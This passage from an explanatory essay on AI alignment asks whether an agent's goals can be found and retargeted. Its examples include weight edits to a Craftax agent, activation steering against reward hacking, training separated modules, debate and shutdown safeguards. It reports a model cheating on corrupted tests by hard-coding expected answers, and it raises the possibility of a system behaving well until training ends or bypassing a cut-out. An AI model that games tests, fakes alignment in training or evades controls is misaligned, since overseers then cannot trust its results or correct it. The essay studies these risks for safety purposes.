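Turner's definition works well for a maze, where every goal is a place, but less well for a system that makes complicated plans. A developer could send a delivery robot to a different house by changing its belief about the address, but the robot might correct the mistake when it saw the number on the door. It is also hard to think of a false belief that would reliably make a robot gentle. The reader similarly argued that editing beliefs would not reliably control a sufficiently intelligent agent. Turner agreed and said he did not consider retargeting the search very practical for artificial general intelligence.

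### Goals in small sets of weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a direct attempt at retargeting, inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earns rewards for achievements such as making tools and fighting monsters, and many of these depend on earlier ones. The researcher chose the game because it might encourage a general ability to plan.

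The first attempt was to find the current goal in the activations. Linear probes could predict which achievement the agent would complete next, or which item it would gather. But probes trained on the raw observations did just as well, because the situation usually made the next step obvious. Adding the activation probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and penalizing changes to the weights. Moving only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of 5 million, into the original agent made it perform as well on the new objective as the retrained copy. Moving the weights for two objectives at once usually made the agent pursue both.

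Each of these small sets of weights is specific to one goal, even though it looks like a goal component. The researcher found no general component that could hold an arbitrary goal, and suspects that the extra training strengthened existing reflexes, such as approaching coal when it is near. Finding the weights also took 50 million steps of additional training for each objective, so the edit changed few weights but required a lot of data.

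### Systems without a split can still be dangerous

A system can have a goal without having a separate component that represents it. The one-line heater keeps a room at 20 degrees and returns it there after someone opens a window, although no separate component holds the setpoint. Whether a system pursues a goal depends on how it responds to obstacles and new situations, which researchers can test without examining its internals.

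Wentworth's reason for comfort is more plausible. If dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one may not be very dangerous. But humans are evidence that dangerous intelligence doesn't require one. Carlsmith points out that a system can have messy goals and still seek power, as people do. A messy system might even be harder to make safe, because its behaviour in new situations would depend on how its impulses interacted.

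The goal of a network with no estimator-controller split can also be changed. In Craftax, changing a small set of weights redirected an agent in which the researcher found no general goal slot. In the plant example, the engineer can move the setpoint by subtracting r from every reading, without knowing how the network works inside. But without the split, developers can't be sure that one local edit will change the goal completely and affect nothing else.

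### What developers can do instead

The easiest way to change the goal is to supply the new one through an input that already affects what the system pursues. In the maze, real cheese redirected the agent better than any edit to the channels. For a language model, the input is an instruction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. The model was given programming problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. It cheated on 27 per cent of the problems. When the prompt included a list of principles against such cheating, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

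Meek and colleagues warn that a model may lose track of its instructions over a long task, and that an adversarial prompt may undo most of their benefit. Anyone else who can write to the model's input can also give it a different goal. If training has given the model an aim that is the same in every conversation, an instruction may only compete with that aim rather than replace it.

Developers can also edit the activations while the model is running, which is called *activation steering*. Meek and colleagues tried two main forms. In the simpler one, they added a fixed vector to the activations at one layer for every token of the model's reasoning. In the other, called capping, they measured how far the activations pointed along a "cheating" direction and lowered that value to a threshold if it was higher. With a threshold of 3, for example, they would reduce a value of 5 to 3 but leave a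 value of 1 unchanged.

Meek and colleagues found the most effective vector by optimisation. They took 108 sentences in which the model had committed to cheating, and adjusted the vector to make those sentences less likely and honest alternatives more likely. Adding this vector reduced cheating from 27 per cent to zero. The share of uncorrupted problems the model solved rose from 75 to 82 per cent, so there was no sign of lost competence. Capping reduced cheating to 3 per cent or less.

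This is good evidence that developers can change a behaviour without finding a goal component or knowing how the model's aims relate to its beliefs. The best vector was one of the hardest to interpret. A method for translating directions into words linked a simpler cheating direction to "trick" and "disguise", but returned mostly digits and fragments for the optimised vector.

In the same study, the simpler direction affected more than cheating on tests. When the model wrote short stories, pushing it along that direction towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and pushing it the other way made them somewhat more honest. That side effect was welcome, but others might not be. The main experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and a second language model judged whether the first had cheated. Removing one bad behaviour is a much smaller change than giving a system a new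 long-term goal.

Further training changes a network's goal without anyone having to understand the network. In the example plant, an engineer who retrains the network with R = 12 does not have to guess which sensor the plant has, because the real sensor supplies the noise during training. Gradient descent can adjust all the weights together, including ones an engineer might miss in a local edit. The Craftax agent also learned each new objective well through further training.

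Retraining the network for a new goal requires data, computing power and a reliable measure of that goal. It may also damage abilities that the new data does not exercise. Good performance afterwards is weaker evidence that the goal has changed if the system can tell that it is in training and has reasons to behave well until training ends, a possibility that Carlsmith's report examines. Even an imperfect tool for reading goals would help, because developers who could see an unwanted goal forming could stop and restart training without having to edit the goal directly.

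A developer could also train for separation from the start. Leeftink and colleagues' tests of a value-gradient loss suggest that an added objective can change what a network stores in memory. A developer could go further and train one module only to predict observations, without access to rewards or goals, then freeze it. A second module would receive the first module's estimate and a goal that varied between episodes. The first module then could not adapt to any particular goal, and the second would have to work with many goals.

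The separation theorem is useful to this designer because it identifies problems where the restriction does not reduce performance. For an LQG plant, two such modules can be optimal for every setting of the cost function. Where the theorem does not hold, the restriction may reduce performance, as it did for the separated controller in the simulations by Choi and colleagues. That controller's acting part used only the estimate, so also giving it the estimate's uncertainty would recover some of the loss. No one appears to have shown that a large, general system trained this way would keep its goals in the second module.

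Finally, developers can use oversight that does not depend on finding the goal. Shah prefers such schemes partly because they still work to some extent with poor interpretability tools. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge. Even if the tools reveal only which neurons are active, one system could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting could not use such limited information. Shah notes that people may disagree about whether using it in debate would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

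Developers can also monitor a system's actions, restrict its access and make sure they can switch it off. A thermal cut-out that disconnects the heater at 30 degrees works equally well for the two-step controller and the one-line box. But the cut-out does not change the temperature the controller aims for, and it protects the room only as long as the controller cannot bypass it.
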